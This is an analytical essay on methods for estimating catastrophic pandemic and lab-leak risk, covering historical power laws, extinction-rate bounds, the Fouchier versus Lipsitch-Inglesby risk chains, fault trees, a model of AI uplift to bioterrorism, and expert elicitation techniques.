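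The chapter appeared in a 2025 World Bank volume, *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, but Madhav and colleagues had already given its main figure, a 2–3% annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, in a 2023 working paper. This figure is hard to reconcile with their own table, where a 2–3% annual chance corresponds to about 22 to 35 million deaths and a toll of 11 to 12 million has an annual chance of about 4%. With either figure, the conclusion that COVID-19 was not a "once in a century" event still holds.

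The simulations also put expected deaths from pandemic influenza higher than an earlier estimate did, at 1.6 million a year compared with about 720,000 in *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017). Dean Jamison worked on both estimates, so the difference reflects a change of method more than a disagreement between separate teams.

Madhav and colleagues call their results a lower bound. They leave out bacteria, diseases carried by insects, pathogens unknown to science, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Their simulations also stop when a disease becomes permanently established in a population, though people may keep dying of it for years. They give no confidence interval for average deaths, because the one they could calculate would reflect only the sampling of simulated years and so would look too precise.

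The two studies roughly agree on the chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918. Marani and colleagues take that pandemic to have killed 32 million people, or about 1.7% of humanity, which would be about 130 million people today. The yearly chance of a pandemic that size is 0.3–0.5% in the simulations and 0.25% on the historical curve. This agreement is some reassurance, though both teams learned about severe pandemics from much the same history.

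Estimates of the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic run from 20 million to 100 million. If the true figure was near the high end, about 5% of humanity died, and the same share today would be almost 400 million people. In the catastrophe model, a pandemic that large happens less than once in a thousand years, even though, by the high estimate, one happened about a century ago. Better medicine could justify some of the difference, but the estimated risk still depends heavily on a single poorly measured event.

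### Why the tail decides the answer

The two studies diverge for pandemics worse than that of 1918. In the simulations, the pandemic expected once in 1,000 years kills about three times as many people as the one expected once in 100 years. On the historical power law, an event ten times rarer is about 26 times as intense. For a three-year pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, extending the historical curve gives an annual chance of about 0.07%, while extending the simulated one gives less than 0.01%. Most of the evidence concerns much smaller epidemics, so it cannot show which extension is right.

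The tail of a curve is the part that covers the rarest and largest events. Beard and colleagues mention a study that assumed an exponential distribution for influenza deaths, which has a much thinner tail than a power law. Suppose that one pandemic in ten kills more than 10 million people. Under a power law with an exponent of −0.71, about one in 260 would kill more than a billion. Under an exponential distribution, the chance would be 0.1¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

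Researchers can use a power law to estimate the chance of pandemics far larger than any in their data. Marani and colleagues did this in a conference abstract from earlier in 2021. They estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would now occur more than once every 12,000 years on average if a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie went even further with deliberate attacks. Previous work had found that casualties from biological and chemical terrorism follow a power law with an exponent of about −0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than x people is then x⁻⁰·⁵. One attack in about 32 kills more than a thousand people, and for 5 billion the sum is:

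(5 billion)⁻⁰·⁵ = 1 ÷ √5,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000014

They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that 10% of attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, for instance through the breakdown of society. That gives an annual extinction risk of 0.0000014, or about one in 700,000.

Researchers repeated the exercise for war, where the data are better. The sizes of 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 gave an exponent of −0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, and a war that large has a 10% chance of killing through biological weapons and then a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the annual risk of extinction from biological warfare is about one in 2 million.

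A small change in the exponent changes these results greatly. At −0.4, one attack in 7,600 kills more than 5 billion people, compared with one in 660,000 at −0.6 and one in 5 billion at −1. The power law must also stop holding at some death toll, because at −0.5 it implies that about one attack in 90,000 would kill more people than are now alive.

The formula also handles small attacks poorly, because it assumes that every attack kills at least one person. The records behind the "one attack a year" include hoaxes and threats, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone. A list of 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015 adds one more death. Counting only fatal attacks would make the estimate about 20 times smaller. The formula also treats casualties as deaths, but most victims of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attack, which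 the paper uses as its example of a large attack, survived.

The paper calls this extrapolation "naive" and warns that the estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Its authors use them only for rough comparisons, and they think the historical data miss the main danger, that advanced biological weapons may become easier to build. The extrapolation could therefore understate future risk even if it overstates past risk.

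### What 200,000 years of survival show

For extinction itself, researchers can use a much longer record. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and no natural disaster has wiped them out. If the risk of extinction is m each year, then:

chance of surviving T years = (1 − m)ᵀ

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this to rule out high values of m. Over 200,000 years it gives:

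| Annual risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Less than 1 in a million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 37% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% | 0.01% |

If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, our survival would be almost unbelievably lucky. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would require moderate luck, so the paper rules it out with only modest confidence. If we count instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, a 10% chance of survival corresponds to an annual risk of 1 in 870,000. Such a percentage is the chance of surviving that long at a given risk. The probability that the risk is that high also depends on one's prior. With Laplace's prior, 200,000 years without extinction give a risk of 1 in 200,002 for the next year.

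The bound covers all natural causes, including unknown ones, so the risk from natural pandemics alone must be lower. This bound is much tighter than any an analyst could get from a few centuries of epidemics.

This calculation does not, however, measure the risk of disasters that leave survivors. A disease could have killed a tenth of humanity many times in prehistory without affecting the result. Even the estimate of a pandemic killing most people every 12,000 years is compatible with it, provided that nearly all such pandemics left enough survivors for humanity to recover. That is plausible because, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live. Diseases have come close to this in isolated populations. After contact with Europeans, the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America lost 98% of their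 people, often to several new diseases at once. To cause human extinction, a disease would also have to reach remote groups and overcome rare genetic resistance.

The bound holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Early humans lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that could once have killed only one group might now spread around the world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but note that only a large increase in risk would matter much. Modern conditions would have to have made extinction from natural disease at least 14 times as likely for the annual risk to exceed 1 in 1,000, or at least 870 times as likely if the tightest bound is correct.

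### Does survival bias the record?

Humanity's survival so far could be worthless as evidence that the risk is low, because any species able to ask about the risk must have survived, however high it was. This effect is called the anthropic shadow. Beard and colleagues report that David Manheim, who studies biological risks, gave it as one reason for uncertainty about what past pandemics show about present risk.

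Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its history. Suppose this happens by chance and would normally take a million years, but extinction usually comes within a thousand. Almost every such species dies out first. The few that succeed do so after about a thousand years on average, so their histories are also short. A record of 200,000 years is therefore good evidence against high risk, even for survivors. In the simplest version of the model, the bias at worst changes the 1 in 87,000 bound to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to 1 in 12,000.

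The result fails if a species cannot develop science early. If doing so always took 195,000 years, every species that managed it would find a record at least that long, and only our last 5,000 years would count as evidence. The paper rejects this as unrealistic. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing was not fixed. But a sceptic could reply that art is a long way from science, and that the slow part of developing science came later.

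Evidence from other species is harder to dismiss, because their survival was not necessary for ours. Even the higher estimates for mammals in the fossil record imply a typical extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000 a year, and the typical human-like species lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Both figures are well within the bounds, so the anthropic shadow probably does not hide a large natural extinction risk.

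This bias matters even less for smaller catastrophes. If a pandemic had killed a tenth of humanity in 1750, plenty of people would have survived to record it, so Marani and colleagues' data should be almost free of the bias. The main limitation of the data is that they cover only four centuries, which is a short time in which to observe very rare events.

### Learning from near misses

Gordon Woo proposed counting near misses to help with short records. This works well for asteroids because geometry tells us how many near misses to expect for each strike. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth has a hundred times the area of the Earth's cross-section, so if we ignore gravity, about a hundred asteroids pass through the circle for each one that strikes. If the true strike rate were 0.004 a year, a century would probably contain no strike but about 40 close passes. Dividing those 40 passes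 by 100 years, and then by the 100 passes per strike, gives the correct rate.

The 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) looks like a near miss for a pandemic. One person in a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others, six of whom then flew to five countries. Outbreaks had begun in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within days of the first reported case in Hong Kong. Health authorities contained the disease, but nobody knows how often they would fail in the same situation. Suppose there were ten comparable scares in fifty years. If on average one in ten becomes a pandemic, the annual rate is about 2%. If it is one in a hundred, the rate is 0.2%, and we can't tell from the scares alone which rate is right.

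Severity is just as hard to judge. Madhav and colleagues warn that a near miss does not necessarily show how bad the event would have been. Near misses still help show where defences are weak, and they make it harder to treat a quiet period as proof of safety.

### When the past is a poor guide

Every estimate from history also assumes that some things have stayed the same. Marani and colleagues combine the severity of epidemics before modern vaccines with the frequency of epidemics since 2000. This makes sense for a new disease that doctors cannot treat, but may overstate the danger from one that they can quickly learn to control. Madhav and colleagues include medicine and public health in their model, but assume that the risk stays constant over the next 25 years. This leaves out the benefits of future vaccine technology and the added risk from deforestation, increasing travel, rising demand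 for meat and growing contact between people and wild animals. They think the risk is probably higher than their assumption implies.

If new diseases emerge more often, the risk rises roughly in proportion. Marani and colleagues calculate that a threefold increase, which they consider consistent with recent trends, would shorten the return time of a pandemic like that of 1918 from 400 years to 127. But it is hard to tell how quickly the rate is changing. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemics between 1990 and 2019, or about 40 a year, and finds increases in many low- and middle-income countries. Marani and colleagues' 2021 results imply fewer than one a year for an overlapping period, because they merged simultaneous outbreaks of a disease and used different records. Better surveillance also detects outbreaks that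 nobody would have recorded in the past.

The same ambiguity affects severity. Madhav and colleagues plotted major outbreaks of animal-borne diseases from 1970 to 1995, then extended the record to 2010 and to 2020. As the record grew longer, the average outbreak size increased and the tail of the distribution became heavier. Outbreaks may be getting worse, or the longer record may contain more of the rare large events that tend to be missing from a short one.

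Biotechnology is a more basic problem because an engineered disease need not resemble any natural one. Germs that evolve to be deadlier often spread less easily, and no known disease combines the highest levels of deadliness and contagiousness with global reach and resistance to treatment. People designing a disease might be able to avoid that trade-off. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe an experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed every infected animal and made a vaccine ineffective. Data on four centuries of epidemics and 200,000 years of human survival are not enough to estimate how likely people are to make and release something similar. For accidental releases from laboratories, researchers have instead tried to estimate the chance of each failure that would have to occur.

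## What is gained and lost by breaking a risk into steps?

Pandemics that began with a laboratory accident are too rare to count, but there are records of laboratory workers catching the diseases they study, and models of how one infection spreads. Decomposition makes use of such partial knowledge. An analyst splits a question into steps, estimates each one separately and combines the answers. When each event has to follow the one before, the rule is multiplication:

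chance of a laboratory pandemic = chance that a worker catches the virus × chance that it then spreads worldwide

Researchers who applied this rule to influenza experiments agreed on the steps and still published answers tens of millions of times apart.

### One chain, two answers

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* reports that the natural virus kills around 60% of people with known infections but does not spread easily from person to person. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties.

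Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a sample calculation. Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories working with dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four safety levels. These occurred over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year), a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. In simple models, a transmissible flu virus then had a 5–60% chance of spreading worldwide, so the risk of a pandemic was about 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year. A second source recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work at a US government institute, which gave a pandemic risk of 0.05–0.6% per full-time worker per year.

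They also multiplied 7 billion people by the share a flu pandemic infects (24–38%) and by a death rate of 1–60%. They report a result of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but multiplying their inputs gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The lower figure looks like an error for 20 million, because their expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year is 0.01% of 20 million.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier replied that an earlier two-step risk estimate had left out the precautions taken in laboratories like his. He kept the two steps but lowered the probability of each.

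| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections on record | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Under 1 in 70,000 person-years, for 10 people | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | No change | ÷ 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | No change | × 0.35 | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No change | × 0.2 | 5 times |
| Chance of infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 times |
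| Starting chance of spread | 5–60% | 5–60% | None |
| Treated worker sheds less virus | No change | ÷ 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No change | ÷ 100 | 100 times |
| Virus less transmissible | No change | ÷ 2 | 2 times |
| Chance of spread after infection | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 times |
| Result per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

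Three round numbers account for most of the gap: the 10 for the facility and the two reductions of 100, which together make a factor of 100,000. The effects of vaccines and drugs on infection, which Fouchier took from published studies, account for a factor of only 14.

The two results describe slightly different events, one in an ordinary level-3 laboratory and the other in a specially equipped one. Fouchier's result makes most sense as the chance of a pandemic, because the 5–60% he started from was the chance of uncontrolled spread. But he calls the event an infection with "onward transmission", which could also mean a single further case. The units differ too, because Fouchier's published probabilities are per person. The table multiplies them by the ten people with access to his laboratory. Undark reported his per-person figure as the yearly risk, next to his figure of "33 billion years",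 which already covers all ten people.

### Which inputs hold up?

*Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, by Lipsitch and Inglesby, goes through the chain step by step. Fouchier had replaced the four infections with "less than one" because none of them involved a virus, but his denominator still included all the years that laboratories had spent on bacteria. If nobody has seen an event in n years of observation, the data are compatible with any rate up to about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even with the full 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15%, barely below the original 0.2%.

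They thought he had also counted some precautions twice. Many of the workers in the original record already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% partly reflects that protection. They estimated from clinical studies that drugs and a well-matched vaccine would reduce a treated worker's infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, well short of 100.

The quarantine factor applies only if somebody notices the exposure. One simulation put the chance that an escape goes undetected at 5–15%. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can't reduce the spread by more than a factor of ten, however well they work. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. The first laboratory's precautions don't protect workers in the laboratory that receives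 such material.

Fouchier based his smallest reduction, a factor of 2, on the argument that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that scientists had justified the ferret experiments as a guide to which viruses threaten humans. If ferrets are a poor guide, the experiments are less risky but also less useful.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier later accepted that his factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines did not exist for every strain, and that safety equipment could not stop somebody from stealing a virus. He still thought the risk negligible. His critics' case against his chain is stronger than his defence of it, but that doesn't establish their own total of 5–60%. Their figure doesn't account for vaccinating workers and monitoring the laboratory for accidents,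 which they had said might lower the risk.

### Fault trees, networks and shared causes

A fault tree sets out this sort of reasoning as a diagram. The analyst starts with the accident to avoid and works back through its causes. At an AND gate all the causes must occur, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. At an OR gate any one is enough, so small probabilities roughly add. Here is a small tree with invented numbers:

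- Contaminated air reaches a worker if the exhaust fan fails (0.1% a year) AND someone mishandles the alarm (3%), which comes to 0.003%.
- A worker is exposed through contaminated air (0.003%) OR a needle accident (1%), which comes to about 1%.
- The virus leaves the laboratory if a worker is exposed (1%) AND nobody notices (10%), which comes to about 0.1% a year.

A perfect fan would hardly change this total, while halving needle accidents would nearly halve it. The thirtyfold difference between fan failures and mishandled alarms is realistic. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) reports about the same ratio from the US government's risk assessment, which found that human error was the main source of laboratory risk.

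Simple trees give wrong results when one cause affects several branches. A Bayesian network accounts for this with an arrow from each cause to everything it influences, and a table giving each variable's probabilities for every combination of its causes' states. Suppose staff notice 90% of exposures. When they notice one, drugs fail 20% of the time and quarantine fails 1% of the time, as in Fouchier's chain. Both fail if nobody notices the exposure.

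| | Exposure noticed | Exposure unnoticed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs fail | 20% | 100% | 28% |
| Quarantine fails | 1% | 100% | 10.9% |
| Both fail | 0.2% | 100% | 10.2% |

An analyst who knew both overall failure rates and multiplied them would get 3.1%, less than a third of the true figure. One who forgot about unnoticed exposures would get 0.2%, a fiftieth of the true figure. Dependence can also make an estimate too high. If the laboratories with the deadliest viruses are the most careful, multiplying the average accident rate by the average death toll overstates the risk.

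The mistake has turned up in an official risk assessment for a planned US animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which Klotz and Sylvester (2014) describe in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. The first assessment implied a chance of about 70% that foot-and-mouth disease would escape and cause an infection within 50 years. The government later lowered this to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly because the analysts had been too optimistic about human error and had handled dependencies badly.

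### From one laboratory to many

A laboratory's own risk can be tiny while the risk from the whole field is not. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, used the formula for at least one escape from n laboratories in y years, where p is the risk per laboratory-year:

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿʸ

For 30 laboratories over ten years, the CDC rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year gives a 45% chance that an infection reaches the community. Fouchier's rate of one in a million gives 0.03%. Klotz multiplied the 0.03% by a 10% chance of worldwide spread and got 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. He assumed that a pandemic would kill 140 million people and calculated an expected toll of 14 deaths a year for each laboratory. He argued that no ethics board would approve a study with that expected toll.

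Fouchier objected that only a handful of laboratories did this work, and that Klotz had given no reason for putting the chance of spread at 10%. The second objection matters more because that figure was at least 3,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Although Klotz had accepted Fouchier's chance of infection, their estimates of the chance of a pandemic were still far apart.

The order of the steps can also matter. In their 2014 worst case, Klotz and Sylvester took the first Kansas estimate, equivalent to a 2.4% chance of an escape each year, and applied it to ten laboratories for ten years. They multiplied the resulting 91% chance of at least one escape by a 30% chance that an escape starts a pandemic, which gave 27%. But at that rate, two or three escapes would be expected, each with its own chance of starting a pandemic. Including all of them raises the chance of a pandemic to 51%.

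### The official assessment

During the funding pause, the US National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. Gryphon's analysts estimated the chances of many kinds of mishap and modelled how these could combine to cause an outbreak. The final report, completed in 2016, was 1,021 pages long.

Gryphon Scientific struggled with the first step of the chain, estimating how often laboratory infections occur. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) shows that Gryphon's draft covered about 100 laboratories over 20 years, mostly working on seasonal flu, and that Gryphon knew of no infections there. It assumed that three had gone unrecorded, a rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year. It gave each infection a 2% chance of causing a local outbreak and each outbreak a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic, so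 each infection had a 0.4% chance of leading to a pandemic. At those rates, the hundred laboratories together would start a pandemic "once every 750-5,000 years". According to Undark, the final report estimated one infection every 3 to 8.5 years in US influenza and coronavirus laboratories, with about 1 in 250 leading to a pandemic. These estimates imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years.

For a single laboratory, the draft's figures imply a risk of about one in 170,000 a year, which falls between the estimates of the two sides in the earlier dispute. Its infection rate is close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's, so almost all the difference from their estimate comes from the chance of spread. Klotz thought Gryphon had underestimated the chance of spread by a factor of fifty by adding a local outbreak as a separate step, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic directly. An extra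 step does no harm if its probability is right, but an analyst who guesses a little low at every step will end up with a final estimate that is far too low. Critics raise the same objection to Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument about AI risk.

Gryphon's staff put little weight on the total. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the government's advisers that the assessment measured how much riskier work on modified viruses was than work on natural ones. The analysts lacked data on absolute risk. No national record of laboratory accidents existed, and they had to borrow most of their human error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Ritterson and Casagrande admitted that without absolute numbers the policy debate had no agreed baseline for acceptable risk.

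Outsiders found the report hard to check. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who advised on the review, told Undark that the report was conscientious but "essentially unauditable." Casagrande himself said it was so long that readers could take from it whatever supported their case. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017 under new oversight rules, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records. In *High Risk Research* (2026), federal auditors at GAO were still recommending that the department publish more about how it assesses such risks.

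### From AI tests to expected deaths

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score does not show how much more likely an attack becomes. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model to connect the two. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

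- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the deaths if it does

Righetti drew on case studies, interviews and a forecasting survey. He estimated the first four inputs separately for biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. He used the same chance of an epidemic (about 20%) and the same number of deaths (2.5 million) for every group. He then supposed that AI let an extra 10% of the graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helped people plan attacks. In his model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups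 that he thinks are much less likely to try than the biologists.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. GovAI, the institute that published the model, gives different numbers on an undated summary page, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

| Estimate | Annual chance of an epidemic, before and after | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
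| Righetti, full report | 0.15% to 1.0% | 2,000 to 14,000 |
| Reviewers' medians, full report | 0.1% to 0.6% | 2,000 to 8,000 |
| GovAI, summary page | 0.1% to 0.6% | About 10,000 |

The full report's figures are the ones to use. The summary page attributes percentages to Righetti that the full report attributes to his reviewers, and its death toll matches neither set of figures. It may date from an earlier draft.

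The difference could affect policy because OpenAI's safety framework sets its threshold for "severe harm" at $100 billion. Righetti values his 12,000 extra deaths a year at about that amount. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 extra deaths would come to about $50 billion. But both estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% interval for the annual risk with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals his best estimate for the risk without AI help.

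His rounded inputs don't reproduce his totals exactly. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths, but he reports 2,000, presumably because he combined ranges of values by simulation.

Testing AI can improve only some of the inputs to a risk estimate. A trial with science graduates would show how many could make a virus with a chatbot's help, but not how many would want to. Righetti puts the share who would want to at about 3 in 100 million graduates a year and assumes that AI help doubles it. If the share stayed the same, the graduates' contribution to the risk would be half as large, whatever the trial found.

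### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Every estimate so far assumes that its list of steps is complete and its logic sound. The chance that this is false is called model uncertainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg include it by splitting the risk into two cases:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A is the claim that the argument is sound. The analyst calculated P(X|A), the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the chance of the disaster if the argument is flawed.

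Take the earlier example of a calculated risk of one in a billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake. If the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance in that case, the sum is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term, the risk from the argument being wrong. A more careful calculation that lowered the first term to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. But the result depends on how high the risk is if the argument fails. If that were only one in a million, and the first term were still one in a billion, the total would be two in a billion.

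Fouchier's figure is very vulnerable to this problem. If his chain has a 99% chance of being sound, and the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, one in 10,000, is right otherwise, the overall risk is about one in a million per laboratory-year. That is more than 30,000 times his highest figure. For his figure to be right within a factor of two, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be below about one in 3 million. Few people could claim that for any argument, and Fouchier had already conceded that one of his factors needed more work. Larger estimates are less sensitive to such flaws. If there were an even chance that the estimate of 0.01–0.1% was mistaken and the true risk was negligible, the overall risk would only halve.

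The formula introduces two new numbers but doesn't supply their values. A critic can make almost any reassuring calculation look alarming by assuming a high enough risk if the calculation is wrong, so the new numbers need as much justification as the original ones.

### Using the steps without the total

Even so, breaking a risk into steps can show people what they disagree about. Once Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier had written out their chains of steps, much of their argument over whether the research was "safe" came down to how often exposures go unnoticed and how well quarantine works when they are noticed, both of which researchers can study.

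Breaking a risk into steps can also give a reliable comparison between two risks when the estimates of their totals are unreliable. Suppose one strain is five times as likely as another to start a pandemic once a worker has caught it. If staff catch both equally often, the first strain carries five times the risk, whether an infection happens once in 500 years or once in a million years. Gryphon relied on this reasoning, since workers overfill a centrifuge tube equally often whatever is in it. The comparison fails if something outside the model affects the strains differently, for instance if thieves are more interested in the dangerous one.

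Breaking a risk into steps also helps researchers decide what to measure next, because they can see which step has the weakest evidence. Ritterson and Casagrande called for a national database of accidents and near misses, like the one airlines have used since the 1970s, and thought that $5 million a year for research and tracking would bring significant progress. With funding from Open Philanthropy, Casagrande's team has since begun watching people work in clinics and simulators to count how often they spill things or skip washing their hands. He told Undark that these studies would probably still miss the largest mistakes, such as an exposed worker ignoring an order not to travel.

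## How should experts be asked, and their answers combined?

There are no records of how many people would release an engineered virus if they could, or of how a modern society copes after losing a tenth of its workforce, so analysts have to ask experts for estimates. In expert elicitation, the organisers plan in advance whom to ask, how to pose the questions and how to combine the answers. These choices matter most when the probabilities are small. In one survey, changing the answer format lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000.

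### Surveys, Delphi and IDEA

In a plain survey, the organisers send everyone the same questions, collect the answers separately and publish an average or a median. The combined answer can be more accurate than one person's. If 25 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 85% of the time.

It is hard to get independent answers from experts. Beard and colleagues point out that people often fill in surveys on existential risk at conferences, where they can influence one another, and that members of a close-knit field tend to share biases. A larger sample does not correct a bias that all the respondents share. The choice of respondents can also skew the result. *There is minimal quality data on expert concern*, a post on an online forum, notes that 42% of the 80 experts in the 2022 forecasting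 tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement encourages people to work on such risks. People who already think a risk is large are more likely to study it, so the results of a survey of those who study it partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from one another without knowing who said what:

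1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and reasons.
3. Experts whose answers are far from the rest have to justify them.
4. Everyone answers again, for one or more further rounds.

Anonymity stops participants from giving a famous professor's estimate more weight than the reasoning behind it justifies, but it doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Some participants move towards the group because they don't want to spoil the result. A panel whose answers narrow from 0.1%–10% to 1%–2% looks much more certain, even if nobody has learned anything.

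In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants research the question and make a private estimate. They then see one another's estimates and argue directly about the differences. Finally, each participant submits a new estimate anonymously, and the organisers combine these rather than seeking a consensus. The discussion can reveal that two people read the question differently, or that one knows of a study the others have missed. It can also make people disagree more, because they may start to identify with opposing camps.

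IDEA organisers usually ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, in the hope that thinking about the extremes will improve it. But *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* found that asking for the range first had no significant effect in eight of nine tests, and that the ranges were no better calibrated. The ranges are still worth collecting because they show how unsure each person is.

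### Weighting experts by test questions

All these procedures can give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know or can soon find out.

For each quantity, an expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert will find about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fall in each band, the distance from the ideal is:

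D = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. With N test questions, it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND.

Suppose a careful expert answers ten test questions, and the four bands contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. D is then 0.044 and the calibration score is 0.83. An overconfident colleague gives ranges that are too narrow, so the bands contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true answers. D is then 0.75 and the score is 0.0018.

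An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower. The two scores are multiplied:

weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Even without the cut-off, the overconfident colleague would have little influence. If the colleague scored 2 for information and the careful expert scored 1, their weights would be 0.0036 and 0.83, and the colleague would have 0.4% of the total weight in the combined answer.

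Beard and colleagues report that, in multiple studies, Cooke's method predicted more accurately than a simple average. Such studies can only use questions whose answers are known. They also need to use different questions to set the experts' weights and to test the results, because using the same questions for both makes weighting look better than it is.

Beard and colleagues doubt that the method suits existential risk, because good test questions are lacking. An organiser could test virologists on the size of the next flu season, but nobody knows whether those who predict it well are also good at judging the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the same problem as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Testing experts directly on small probabilities would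 take hundreds of questions, because most rare events don't happen, whichever expert's estimates are more accurate.

Organisers have tried weighting experts in other ways. They can ask experts to rate one another, though the ratings may reflect reputation more than accuracy. They can also favour people who give consistent answers. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts about future sea-level rise twice, two years apart, and forbade them to look up their first answers. But an expert whose estimate changed could have been guessing both times or learned something in between.

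### Choosing a rule for combining answers

Equal weights still leave the choice of formula. Suppose five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20%. Their mean is 6.2% and their median is 1%. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃ × odds₄ × odds₅)^(1/5)

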